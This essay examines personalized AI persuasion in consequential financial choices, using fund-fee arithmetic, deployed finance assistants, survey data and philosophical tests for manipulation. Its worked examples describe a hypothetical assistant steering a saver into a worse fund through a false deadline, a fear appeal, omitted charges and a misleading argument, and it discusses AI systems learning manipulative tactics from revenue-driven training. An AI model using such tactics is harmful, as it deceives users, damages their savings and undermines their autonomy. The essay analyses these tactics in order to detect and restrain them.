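# Personalized AI Persuasion and User Autonomy in Consequential Decisions

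## What personalized persuasion is and where it meets consequential decisions

Personalized persuasion uses information about a particular person to try to change what that person believes or does. Good salespeople have long done this from memory. Software can do it for millions of people at once. A banking app can choose offers based on a customer's card spending, and a chatbot with access to her accounts can build an argument around her salary, her debts and the car she hopes to buy. Personalized persuasion matters most in consequential decisions, which have large or hard-to-reverse effects on money, health, work or legal position. Much of the best evidence comes from retail investing, where people invest their own savings, because trades leave records and regulators monitor the firms that handle them.

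Suppose a woman with $100 a month to invest asks an assistant linked to her bank account which of two index funds to buy. The funds track the same shares and differ only in their fees. Fund B would leave her with more money, but the assistant's provider earns more if she picks Fund A.

Five things link her question to her savings: data about her, the system's objective, the choice of message, her decision and its result. The data are her balance, her salary, what she has left at the end of the month and perhaps a remark she made last spring about hating paperwork. The objective is whatever the provider has built or instructed the system to achieve, which could be a good outcome for her, more time in the app or more sales of Fund A. That objective shapes the message. The assistant can name one fund or list both, put A at the top, mention A's low purchase charge but omit its high exit charge,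 or send a reminder on payday. She then decides, and the result may take thirty years to appear.

Her data are equally useful for either objective. An assistant built to help her needs the $100 figure to work out that B is cheaper for her, but one built to sell A can use the same figure to find the comparison that makes A look cheap.

A recommendation presents one option as the one to take. Personalization fits something to the person who receives it, but that need not be the recommendation itself. A provider could recommend A to everybody and tailor only the reasons. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of personalization. Style-based personalization adapts the manner of communication, so that a talkative customer gets a talkative assistant while the argument stays the same. Context-based personalization adapts the framing and emphasis of the argument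 to the customer's circumstances and values, for instance by presenting a fund as a way to pay for a daughter's degree.

Choice architecture is how someone orders, frames and times the options and sets the defaults. No provider can avoid it, because one of the two funds has to come first on the screen. Steering means moving users toward an option the provider has chosen, whether or not it is good for them. A provider has a conflict of interest when it gains from a choice that is worse for the user, even if it never acts on that conflict. The woman's autonomy is at stake as well as her money. Autonomy here means her capacity to decide by her own reasons, with a fair chance to understand and weigh them. Influence on her becomes manipulation roughly when it bypasses or corrupts her reasoning, though philosophers disagree about the exact point.

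The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), which regulates capital markets in the Canadian province, uses the term "digital engagement practices" for design features that encourage people to use a trading app more often or in a certain way. The term covers push notifications, badges for trading and lists of the most-traded assets. It also covers features the OSC considers helpful, such as security alerts and tools that track progress toward a savings goal.

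### Funds, fees and the firms that sell them

An index fund holds the shares in a published list, such as the 500 companies of the S&P 500, and aims to match the list's return. Two funds that track the same index hold nearly the same shares, so they differ mainly in cost, and small differences in cost grow over time. If $10,000 earns 6% a year before fees, it will grow to about $55,800 after 30 years in a fund with a 0.1% annual fee, but to about $48,400 in a fund with a 0.6% fee, a difference of about $7,400.

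Comparison gets harder when funds charge in more than one way. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, model a saver who pays an amount x into a fund each period. The fund deducts a fixed charge β from every purchase and takes a share α of the final balance. The saver ends up with

(x − β)(1 − α) × (a factor that depends only on how the index moved).

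That last factor is identical for two funds on the same index, so it drops out of the comparison. If Fund A charges $1 per purchase and 3% at the end, while Fund B charges $2 and 1%, then for the woman with $100 a month, A gives 99 × 0.97 = 96.03 and B gives 98 × 0.99 = 97.02. B leaves her with more whether the market rises or falls. Fund A is therefore a dominated option for her, one that leaves the chooser worse off than an available alternative whatever happens.

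For a saver with $40 a month the order flips, with 37.83 from A against 37.62 from B. In general A is the better fund whenever x is smaller than

[β_B(1 − α_B) − β_A(1 − α_A)] / (α_A − α_B),

which comes to $50.50 with these charges. Neither fund is bad in itself, then. The fact that settles the matter is how much this customer invests, and an assistant with access to her bank account may have that fact when a printed brochure could not.

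When one option dominates another, researchers can identify harm without guessing how much risk the saver likes. Many investment choices can't be tested this way. Rahman and colleagues study what they call preference-sensitive decisions, where several options are defensible and the right one depends on how a person weighs growth against risk. Steering can change such a choice without causing a measurable loss.

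Trading apps also offer options, which are riskier. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price up to a set date. It costs a fraction of the share's price, so gains and losses are large relative to the amount paid. If the share's price has not moved past the fixed price in the right direction by that date, the buyer loses everything she paid.

Many brokers now charge no commission on share trades. In the United States, they often earn money instead through payment for order flow. The broker sends customers' orders to buy and sell shares to a large trading firm, which pays the broker for the orders, fills them, and aims to profit from the small gap between buying and selling prices. A broker paid this way earns more when customers trade more, whether or not the trades are wise. The OSC warns investors that even "commission-free" trades may have indirect costs.

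An investment adviser sells advice and, in the United States, owes clients a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their interest. Brokers there must follow a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, when they recommend securities to retail customers. Greubel and colleagues explain that a broker cannot satisfy this rule by disclosure alone and must consider costs and reasonably available alternatives. A robo-adviser uses an algorithm to choose a portfolio based on a customer's characteristics, and may also buy the investments and rebalance them. Greubel and colleagues distinguish robo-advisers from advice-only systems, which make recommendations and leave the customer to act on them. The assistant in the opening example is an advice-only system.

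### Assistants already in use

Real products now come close to that example. On May 15, 2026, OpenAI released a preview of a personal finance feature to US users on ChatGPT's Pro plan, and on June 25 it extended the preview to the Plus plan. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 200 million people a month already brought money questions to the chatbot. Users of the feature can link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions, which gives ChatGPT access to their balances, transactions, investments and debts. They can also tell it things that aren't in their bank records, such as a loan from their parents or a plan to buy a car early next year, and ChatGPT can save these as "financial memories" for later conversations.

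The feature has since reached free users in the United States. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, a help page, also describes an optional link to credit reports from the credit bureau Experian. ChatGPT cannot move money or make trades, and OpenAI states that it is not a fiduciary, a registered investment adviser or a broker-dealer. But OpenAI wants users to be able to apply for a recommended credit card inside ChatGPT, with partners such as the software company Intuit. It may also accept financial-services advertisers that meet its criteria.

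OpenAI's launch announcement showed two ChatGPT answers to a request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT gave general tips: cut takeout from five times a week to two, cancel unused subscriptions, and automate a transfer on payday. With linked accounts, it cited a $110,000 salary and about $1,620 spent on dining and drinks since February, then proposed a $450 monthly cap on dining and an automatic transfer of $500. Both answers recommend spending less and automating the saving, but the second also includes facts about the user's own spending, which she can check and which are good reasons to act. Rahman and colleagues are therefore only partly right to treat the pair as one recommendation presented in two ways. The second answer is both more informative and more persuasively presented, and separating the effects of the two requires an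 experiment.

Bank of America's assistant Erica is older, having launched in 2018. By August 2025, it had served nearly 50 million users and passed three billion interactions, according to the bank's *A Decade of AI Innovation* (2025). These figures are weak evidence about generative AI, because Erica doesn't use a large language model. The bank's *Get the answers you need* explains that Erica interprets a customer's question with machine learning and then selects a reply from a predefined set. That set held more than 700 replies in 2025. Erica can place trades in eligible accounts at Merrill, the bank's investment arm, but the bank says that it "does not provide investment advice".

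Erica still personalizes its messages. Customers have received and interacted with more than 1.7 billion "proactive, personalized insights", including warnings about where a balance is heading, cash-back deals matched to past spending, and notices that a customer qualifies for the bank's rewards program. Erica tailors who gets which message and when. A generative system can also tailor the argument and answer objections to it. Bank of America has so far brought that technology to the staff side. In July 2026, it described how service representatives use a separate generative AI tool, EricaAssist, to summarize why a client is calling and to recommend next steps based partly on the client's relationship with the bank (Bank of America, 2026).

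Estimates of how many investors rely on such tools depend heavily on how pollsters ask. Opinium's *AI and Investing* surveyed 2,000 UK adults between June 9 and 12, 2026, including 836 retail investors. Of the investors, 54% had used AI for information related to investing, and 43% said they would use it when choosing where to invest. The first figure includes a lot of light use. While 14% had used AI to explain financial terms, only 11% had used it to generate ideas about what to invest in. Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026) reports a much lower figure from the fund company Fidelity International, which found that 23% of UK retail investors use AI to help inform investment decisions. Similarly, 25% of Opinium's investors named AI as a source they would use for information today. Probably about a quarter of UK retail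 investors regularly rely on AI for investing and about half have ever tried it.

The age pattern holds across both surveys. In Opinium's sample, 78% of investors aged 18 to 34 had used AI for investing information, compared with 22% of those aged 55 and over. Among people who had begun investing within the past year, 65% had used it. So the investors most likely to use AI tend to be those with the least experience to check its answers against. Among those who had used AI when they started investing, 31% said they felt more comfortable asking it questions than asking a real person.

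### Slow feedback, compounding errors and quality that users cannot see

Someone who follows a bad restaurant tip finds out that evening, but the woman who buys Fund A may never learn that she was badly advised. Share prices can easily move by 10 or 20% in a year, which makes a fee difference of half a percentage point hard to notice. After a good decade her fund will have grown a lot, and she will have every reason to feel well advised, since she never sees what she would have had with Fund B. Meanwhile the extra fees add up, and if she invests through a savings plan, she buys more of Fund A every month without having to reconsider the choice.

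She also has trouble judging the advice when she gets it. For example, OpenAI's own sample answer for the user with linked accounts overstates the likely savings. Dining expenses of about $1,620 between February 1 and May 9 come to roughly $500 a month, so a cap of $450 would save about $50, not the $200 listed in the plan. The same check on the other categories brings the total to between $240 and $350 a month, compared with the projected $705, so a user who set up the suggested $500 transfer could find herself short. Nothing suggests any intent to mislead, but the answer is fluent, friendly and specific, and most readers would miss the error. Ordinary users also lack the expert help that OpenAI had in evaluating the feature, which involved more than 50 finance professionals. The default model scored 79 out of 100 on the company's benchmark.

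User satisfaction is a weak measure of whether advice is good. When Greubel and colleagues had a chatbot promote the worse of two funds, participants rated its advice 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.08 when it promoted the better one. A provider that tracked only customer ratings would see just a small drop. Some users also act on advice without checking it. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by the personal finance site NerdWallet in which one in five Americans who had followed AI financial advice acted on it immediately, without asking a follow-up question. Nearly a third said following it had hurt their finances.

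People who cannot judge the quality of financial information themselves usually rely on someone else to police it, but many wrongly assume that a regulator does this for information from AI. On July 24, 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some. In the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, yet 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% expected official compensation if the advice went wrong. The FCA does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, though it would probably regulate a tool set up specifically to give financial advice.

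## Tests for telling helpful tailoring from manipulation

A regulator overseeing AI financial advice would need a way to tell manipulation from helpful tailoring, as would a provider that wanted to keep its own assistant honest. Philosophers have proposed several tests but still disagree, and the Journal of Practical Ethics has devoted a special issue to debating what manipulation is and how wrong it is. A plain lie fails all of the tests, but applying them to a less obvious example shows where they differ.

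The woman with $100 a month is still choosing between Fund A ($1 per purchase and 3% at the end) and Fund B ($2 and 1%). B leaves her with about 1% more. Suppose her provider told her when she signed up that it earns more from A. Its assistant might recommend a fund in any of these ways:

- Tailored facts: the assistant sees that she can spare $100 a month, works out that B will leave her with more, and shows her the sum.
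- One-sided case: it points out that A charges half as much as B for each purchase, which is true, and leaves out A's exit charge.
- False deadline: it tells her that A's low purchase charge ends tonight, when in fact the charge is permanent.
- Fear appeal: she once mentioned that she is afraid of running out of money in old age, as her mother did. On payday the assistant reminds her of this and suggests putting money into A.
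- Misleading argument: it recommends B because B rose 14% last year, and lets her infer that B beat A. Both funds rose 14%, since they track the same index.

In the three versions that promote A, the provider has told the assistant to sell A. With the tailored facts, the assistant's task is to find the fund that is better for her and show her why. With the misleading argument, its task is to get her into that fund by whatever argument works.

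### Four accounts of manipulation

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the most influential account in work on technology, defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. It contrasts manipulation with persuasion, which openly offers arguments or incentives, and with coercion, which leaves a person only one acceptable option. Unlike someone who hands over her wallet at gunpoint, a manipulated person doesn't fully know why she acted as she did. Manipulators usually exploit a vulnerability, such as a bias or a low mood, and they do better when they target one person's particular weakness, but the definition requires only that the influence be hidden.

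Susser and colleagues' account works best on a case from 2017, when an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state. But if an advertiser had used such information, few of the teenagers would have known why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment. Susser and colleagues also give the example of a man who shouldn't drink. Friends who show off martinis in front of him are tempting him openly, so they aren't manipulating him. Friends who quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing he will see them, are manipulating him, even though he makes a better decision as a result.

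Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, until she cancels. She can see what he is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that an open influence is either irresistible, and so coercion, or resistible, in which case she has acted on bad reasons. That reply is hard to accept because it rules out pressure that is resistible, plainly visible and still manipulative. Klenk also describes a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. Although she knows how the targeting works, she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

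Klenk also objects that a hidden-influence test makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices. On that test, a car buyer who sees through a sneaky salesman was not manipulated, and policymakers might conclude that they should train buyers instead of restraining salesmen. Susser and colleagues can answer much of this objection because they focus on manipulative *practices*, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A failed attempt can still be such a practice.

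On a second account, from Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), to manipulate someone is to try to make her mental states fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello in this sense by giving him false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and a jealousy out of proportion to the facts. In the 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle describes manipulation more simply as influence that works by introducing a mistake.

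Nagging is hard for this account to explain. A parent who gives in and buys the phone may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings, and may just be tired. A defender can reply that giving in against one's own better judgment is itself a mistake, which saves the account but stretches the meaning of "mistake". The account must also specify whose standards apply. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's, so a salesman who sincerely thinks panic is the right response to a 2% fall in the market would not be manipulating customers he causes to panic. Werner (2024) argues that such an account cannot ignore whether the influencer's view of the ideal is valid. The problem is worse with software, because it is unclear whether the relevant standards belong to the model, its developer or the firm that wrote its instructions.

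The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, as quoted by Susser and colleagues, calls an influence manipulative "to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" the target's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition allows for degrees of manipulation and doesn't require secrecy, so it covers the guilt trip. It fits the false deadline especially well, because the deadline leaves the customer no time to think. But a loud phone alert from a bank while a thief is draining a customer's account doesn't invite reflection either, and nobody would call it manipulative. Sunstein could answer that the alert engages her judgment sufficiently for an emergency. Susser and colleagues point out a problem with that answer. Sunstein thinks hidden manipulation might be justified to save a kidnapping victim, but by the same reasoning, a justified influence on the kidnapper seems to engage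 his judgment "sufficiently" and so wouldn't be manipulation.

Klenk's own proposal concerns the influencer's attitude. A manipulator chooses a method to make someone do, think or feel something, without regard for whether it reveals any reasons the person has to go along. Klenk calls this careless influence. It covers the guilt trip, the baby advertisements and the false deadline, whether or not the victim noticed. The test is so broad that a baker who puts fresh loaves by the door because the smell sells them would also count as a manipulator. Klenk accepts such results and treats manipulation as a morally neutral category that includes harmless cases. A regulator who adopted the test would therefore need a second one to decide which careless influence to stop.

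### Incentives, and what "intent" can mean for software

These accounts mostly assume that the manipulator has a mind. But an assistant trained to increase sales might learn to use the fear appeal without anyone at the company having thought of it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, address such cases by breaking manipulation into four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

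A system has an incentive for a behavior if the behavior increases its reward during training. Researchers can draw this as a chain of causes. If a developer rewards the assistant for sales of Fund A, the chain might run from its message to the woman's beliefs about charges, her purchase, and the reward. The assistant then has an incentive to change those beliefs, accurately or not. If another chain runs through her fear, it also has an incentive to frighten her. It may still never do so, for example because training never led it to try. A system can also manipulate without any such incentive, by copying tactics from the novels and web pages in its training data.

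Intent is meant to separate a one-off accident from a pattern. Carroll and colleagues count a behavior as intended if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. They don't claim that the system is conscious or excuse its designers. They take one more precise definition, with four conditions, from Henry Ashton's work on criminal law. In the one-sided case, the assistant must have had an alternative, such as listing both charges. It must also be able to observe whether she buys, foresee that the omission will make her more likely to buy, and benefit from the purchase by its own objective. Foresight is the difficult condition to establish, since nobody can simply read off what a language model predicts.

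Testers can also change how the system's actions affect the world and check whether it adapts, which doesn't require examining its internals. Suppose developers made payday reminders useless for selling funds, and after retraining, the assistant switched to messaging customers late at night, when they worry more. That would be good evidence that it was pursuing the sale and hadn't just learned a habit of writing on payday.

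A company can be judged by a simpler standard. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who thinks a person can manipulate others without intending to, as long as they intend some goal and are reckless about how they reach it. A provider that rewards its assistant for sales and never examines how the assistant makes them seems to fit that description, whatever one concludes about the machine.

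Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. She might know that an assistant is recommending a fund but not how it chose its words, and Carroll and colleagues find no general rule for which kind of ignorance counts. Research on AI still usually starts with covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for instance, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that can sometimes backfire.

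A test for harm needs a baseline. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. The woman might otherwise have left her $100 a month in an account that pays no interest. If the false deadline pushes her into Fund A and the index rises for thirty years, she ends up much richer, so by this definition the lie did not harm her. But compared with what an honest assistant would have done, it cost her about 1% of her savings. The comparison with an honest assistant is better for judging an adviser, because she came for advice and the provider could have given her the right answer with no extra effort.

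Carroll and colleagues argue that a system can intentionally influence people without manipulating them. For example, a program that chooses math exercises has to change what students believe, and students can sensibly agree to that. Some researchers would instead treat every intentional influence as manipulation, which avoids having to distinguish it from helpful tailoring.

### Process harm and outcome harm

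*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes outcome harm, the damage done by the resulting choice, from process harm, the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning. Someone persuaded by a bad argument to buy a good fund may suffer process harm without outcome harm. Under the paper's definition, output is manipulative if it exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, and does so in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

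On this view, manipulation always involves process harm, whether or not the outcome is bad. Rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still lead to a bad outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone persuaded to feed a child a nutritious meal who has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same distinction and measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and behavior.

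El-Sayed and colleagues rank personalization lowest of six persuasive mechanisms for risk of process harm, below altering the choice environment, building rapport and seeming human, with deception and manipulative strategies at the top. An assistant that recommends the train can mention speed to a traveler in a hurry and emissions to one who worries about the climate, and both get a real reason. Rational persuasion even requires some tailoring, because El-Sayed and colleagues don't count technical arguments that the listener can't follow as rational persuasion and see them as closer to manipulation in disguise. But the low ranking applies to personalization on its own. Personalization also makes other tactics more effective, and they note that fearmongering may work better on someone prone to anxiety.

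Process harm is a practical test for financial advice because a provider can look for it in the assistant's messages before release, without waiting decades for the result. In preference-sensitive decisions, where steering may cause no measurable loss, a misleading argument may be the only thing an outside observer could object to. The two kinds of influence are not always easy to separate, since one message can contain both. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about her body.

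### Where the tests disagree

The table shows the results of applying the tests to the five recommendations. The results for the fear appeal are based on the assumption that the woman remembers the provider's interest in A and recognizes that the assistant is playing on her worry.

| Test | Tailored facts (B) | One-sided case (A) | False deadline (A) | Fear appeal (A) | Misleading argument (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
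| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm all present (Carroll and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Process harm (El-Sayed and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
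| Outcome harm if she follows the advice | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Carroll and colleagues don't require all four dimensions; that row shows the result of requiring them all. This combined test would not count the fear appeal or the misleading argument as manipulation, though a lawmaker might favor it because it sounds careful.

The tests differ most on the fear appeal. It contains no false statement, and the woman can see how it works, so it resembles an open guilt trip. It is manipulative on Noggle's account because her fear is a reason to save but not a reason to prefer A. If anything, someone afraid of running out of money should want the cheaper fund. The "probably" for process harm reflects El-Sayed and colleagues' description of fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers, which a plain reminder doesn't do. The tests would agree more if the assistant had quietly picked payday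 because her messages showed that she worries most on that day, since the timing would also be a hidden influence.

Knowing the provider's interest doesn't make the one-sided case acceptable. She may suspect that the assistant favors A, but she still doesn't know about the exit charge. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the general point with someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by telling him about recent crashes that really happened. Sunstein's test is less decisive here, because the assistant gives her a true figure to think about but withholds the one she needs.

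A provider that checked only whether customers ended up in the right fund would find nothing wrong with the misleading argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), the philosopher Massimo Renzo counts it as manipulation to make people do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The woman has also learned to choose funds by last year's return, which could lead her to a more expensive fund next time if nobody steers her toward the cheaper one.

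Under Klenk's test, even the tailored facts could be manipulative. Suppose the provider showed her the same sum only because it had sold more funds in trials, and would have shown her a false one if that had sold better. The test would then count the message as manipulative even though its wording was the same, so a transcript alone isn't enough to apply the test.

### Nudges and defaults

No provider can avoid choice architecture, so some people defend using it deliberately. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call a feature of that architecture a *nudge* if it predictably changes behavior without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. A surgeon, for example, must describe an operation by its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate, or give both and put one first. Defenders of nudges argue that if some framing is unavoidable, choosing one deliberately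 can't be manipulative. They add that many nudges help people. Carroll and colleagues cite organ donation, where making people opt out instead of opting in greatly increases registrations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the first argument with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. Jones, on his way to a job interview, uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. He could have avoided that bump, even though some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a provider can't be blamed for listing some fund first, but customers can ask why it is Fund A. They could accept sorting by cost for someone who invests $100 a month, but not sorting by the provider's earnings, unless they knew about it.

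The argument from benefit is stronger, but it defends only particular nudges. An automatic payday transfer into savings and a default that sends the same transfer into A both rely on people's tendency to leave defaults alone, so that tendency can't be what makes one acceptable and the other not. Susser and colleagues object to nudges that are hidden and exploit a vulnerability, and think most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are acceptable. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, separate whether an influence is manipulation from whether it is wrong. They think its wrongness depends on who benefits, how vulnerable the user is, how easily she can reverse the step, and how unequal the two sides are in power. That seems the right way to treat defaults. The savings transfer may bypass the user's deliberation a little and still be justified, particularly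 if she can cancel it in one tap.

Personalization weakens the comparison with ordinary nudges. A cafeteria shelf looks the same to everyone, so a customer who thinks the manager has hidden the fruit can point to it. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, uses the term *hypernudge* for nudging driven by large amounts of data. Susser and colleagues describe hypernudges as hidden and aimed at particular individuals' vulnerabilities, which makes them much harder to resist. An app could put A first only for customers who seldom scroll, and change the order again if they started to, and no customer would see anyone else's screen. Carroll and colleagues report a legal worry about personalized advertising. Courts often ask how a reasonable person would have understood an advertisement, but that helps little when a firm aimed it at one individual at a particular moment in her day, and the firm may not be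 able to recover what it showed her.

### Whether later approval settles the matter

One possible test is to ask the user. If the woman is glad five years later that she bought Fund A, it may seem paternalistic to insist that someone manipulated her. Carroll and colleagues see promise in asking people how they want a system to influence them, and whether they approve of a change once it has happened. This method at least ties manipulation to what users themselves want.

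But the assistant may have shaped the standards she uses to answer. After five years of messages about low purchase charges, she may sincerely believe that purchase charges are what matter in a fund, and fund A does well by that standard. Her approval would then be partly a result of the assistant's influence, and a very effective manipulator would get the most approval.

Parents, teachers and friends shape what people want, so discounting every preference that someone else helped to form would leave nobody with any. Susser and colleagues accept this and follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom an autonomous person is only "part author" of her life. She needs to be able to treat her own reasons as the ones that count. They also quote Allen Wood, who asks which ways of choosing people would endorse if they considered the matter clearly and without error. The useful question for the woman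 is therefore whether she would still approve after learning how the assistant chose its messages, what A's exit charge is and what B would have paid.

People can approve of a result and still resent the method. The man whose friends posted the calorie articles is glad he didn't drink, but he would still feel manipulated if he found out why they posted them. Approval given in advance is stronger evidence that the influence was acceptable, as when someone asks an app to nag her about saving. Agreement between users and similar people who never used the system is also stronger evidence, though Carroll and colleagues warn that choosing the comparison group involves value judgments. Later approval is some evidence, but it isn't conclusive if the system helped shape the standards users judge it by.

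### Questions for a designer or a judge

Someone reviewing an assistant doesn't have to choose one philosophical account of manipulation. They can ask four questions that together cover most of the issues, each of which identifies something the others miss.

One test is whose goal the message serves. To judge this, a reviewer can look at the provider's instructions to the assistant and at what the provider rewards in training, rather than rely on the reply's friendly tone. A provider may earn money from good advice, so profit doesn't prove manipulation. An instruction to sell one product to everyone, including people who would do better with another, comes close to proving it.

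Another test is whether the method would still work if the assistant disclosed it. The tailored facts would be just as persuasive if the assistant added, "I used $100 because that is what you can spare," but the one-sided case would not be if it added, "I left out the exit charge because it would put you off." How customers actually react to such disclosures is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment. The test would also miss some open pressure, such as a guilt trip that works even on people who recognize it.

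That is one reason to ask whether the user can contest the influence. She should be able to see which facts about her the assistant used, correct them, hear the case for the other fund and take her time. If she asks how A did last year and gets an honest answer, she can see that the argument for B is misleading. To contest a decision, she must also be able to undo it at a reasonable price, so A's 3% exit charge makes any tactic that hurries her into that fund harder to justify.

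Finally, a tester can check whether the advice changes with the payment by giving the assistant the same customer twice, with fund A paying the provider more the first time and fund B the second. If B is the better fund for her, an adviser working from her interests should recommend it both times. A single recommendation of B isn't enough evidence, since B may happen to be the fund that pays more. This is mostly a thought experiment with a human adviser, but a tester can run it on software thousands of times. The tester should also compare the reasons the assistant gives, because it could recommend B both times and still mislead her about why.

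## How business incentives shape what an assistant recommends

A provider can end up with an assistant that pushes Fund A even if nobody at the company writes a misleading message. The provider only has to measure something that earns it money, test many messages, and keep the ones that increase that measure.

### From a sales target to a tailored message

Business incentives start to shape recommendations when a company chooses what to measure. A fund company can't see whether a customer will be better off in thirty years, but it knows within seconds whether she tapped "buy". Managers therefore tend to set targets such as clicks, trades, revenue or time spent in the app. A broker that earns payment for order flow has an obvious reason to count trades.

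The marketing team or a language model then writes several versions of a message, and the app shows each version to a random group of customers. The results train a statistical model to predict who responds to which version. Perhaps new investors respond to a simple chart, and people who have just been paid respond to almost every version. When the next customer opens the app, the software predicts how likely she is to buy after seeing each version and shows her the one most likely to lead to a purchase. The software then adds her response to the data used to train the model.

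Software can learn which sales messages work without anyone knowing why they work. If one version sells well because it leaves out the exit charge, the software will use it more, and the sales figures won't show why it succeeded. Engagement optimization works the same way but targets visits or minutes instead of sales. An app that optimizes for visits may keep sending price alerts to a customer who checks her portfolio whenever she is worried, because she always opens them.

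The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) describes this loop in *Hyperpersonalisation* (2025), a report on how financial firms tailor their apps and websites. Firms collect data about a customer, draw conclusions about her and change what she sees. Her reaction then improves the next prediction. The AFM cites research that estimates traits such as risk attitude and materialism from transactions, phone use and chatbot conversations, though with far from perfect accuracy. It also describes a possible "autonomous choice architect", a system that fully replaces the human designer and keeps adjusting the screen to maximize one objective.

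### An invented example with two funds

A simple model shows how better persuasion can change what a firm wants to sell. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers are invented. For each user u, the system picks the message a that maximizes

(1 − k)U(a,u) + kR(a,u).

U is the expected benefit to the user, R is the provider's expected revenue, and k is the weight on revenue, between 0 and 1. The system optimizes only for user benefit at k = 0 and only for revenue at k = 1. A firm that rewards its system purely for sales has in effect set k to 1, even if nobody entered a value.

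Suppose the firm earns $10 when a customer buys a low-fee fund and $40 when she buys a high-fee one. The high-fee fund costs her $300 more over the years and gives her nothing extra.

| Pitch | Revenue per sale | Customers who accept | Expected revenue per customer | Expected extra cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fee fund | $10 | 90% | $9 | $0 |
| High-fee fund, generic pitch | $40 | 20% | $8 | $60 |
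| High-fee fund, tailored pitch | $40 | 35% | $14 | $105 |

With only the generic pitch available, even a firm that cares only about revenue will recommend the low-fee fund, because doing so earns it $9 rather than $8. Its customers get good advice because its pitch for the high-fee fund is weak. Once tailoring raises acceptance of the high-fee fund to 35%, the firm earns more by recommending that fund, although neither the funds nor the payments have changed. Any acceptance rate above 22.5% would have been enough.

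By switching from the low-fee fund to the high-fee one, the firm gains $5 per customer, while customers lose an average of $105 each, or $21 for every extra dollar the firm earns. Across 100,000 customers, the firm gains $500,000 and customers lose $10.5 million. These losses don't include the harm to people who would have started investing but now don't. They make up 55 of every 100 customers, because 90 would have bought the low-fee fund and only 35 buy the high-fee one.

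A firm that gave some weight to its customers' losses would rarely make this trade, provided that it measured those losses. In this example, the firm would favor the high-fee fund only if k is above about 0.95. Many firms measure customer ratings instead, and in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, ratings fell only slightly when the chatbot promoted the worse fund.

A system that can tell customers apart also earns the firm more than one that gives everybody the same pitch. Suppose half of customers accept the tailored pitch 50% of the time and the other half only 20% of the time. The firm then earns the most by pitching the high-fee fund to the persuadable half, for an expected $20 each, and the low-fee fund to the rest, for $9 each. Its average rises to $14.50 per customer. The persuadable half lose $150 each on average, while the rest get good advice, so an inspector posing as a skeptical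 customer would find nothing wrong.

### What financial firms do today

Most financial firms still do little personalization. The AFM interviewed experts, software providers and a small group of banks, investment firms and crypto companies, and found that firms mostly make minor adjustments for broad groups of customers. A bank might show a banner for investment accounts only to people with at least €30,000 in assets, or an investment app might vary its list of most-traded stocks by country. In a Deloitte survey of 349 banks worldwide that the AFM cites, 18% sent personalized messages, rising to 61% among the most digitally advanced banks. However, firms usually choose these messages from a library of standard texts.

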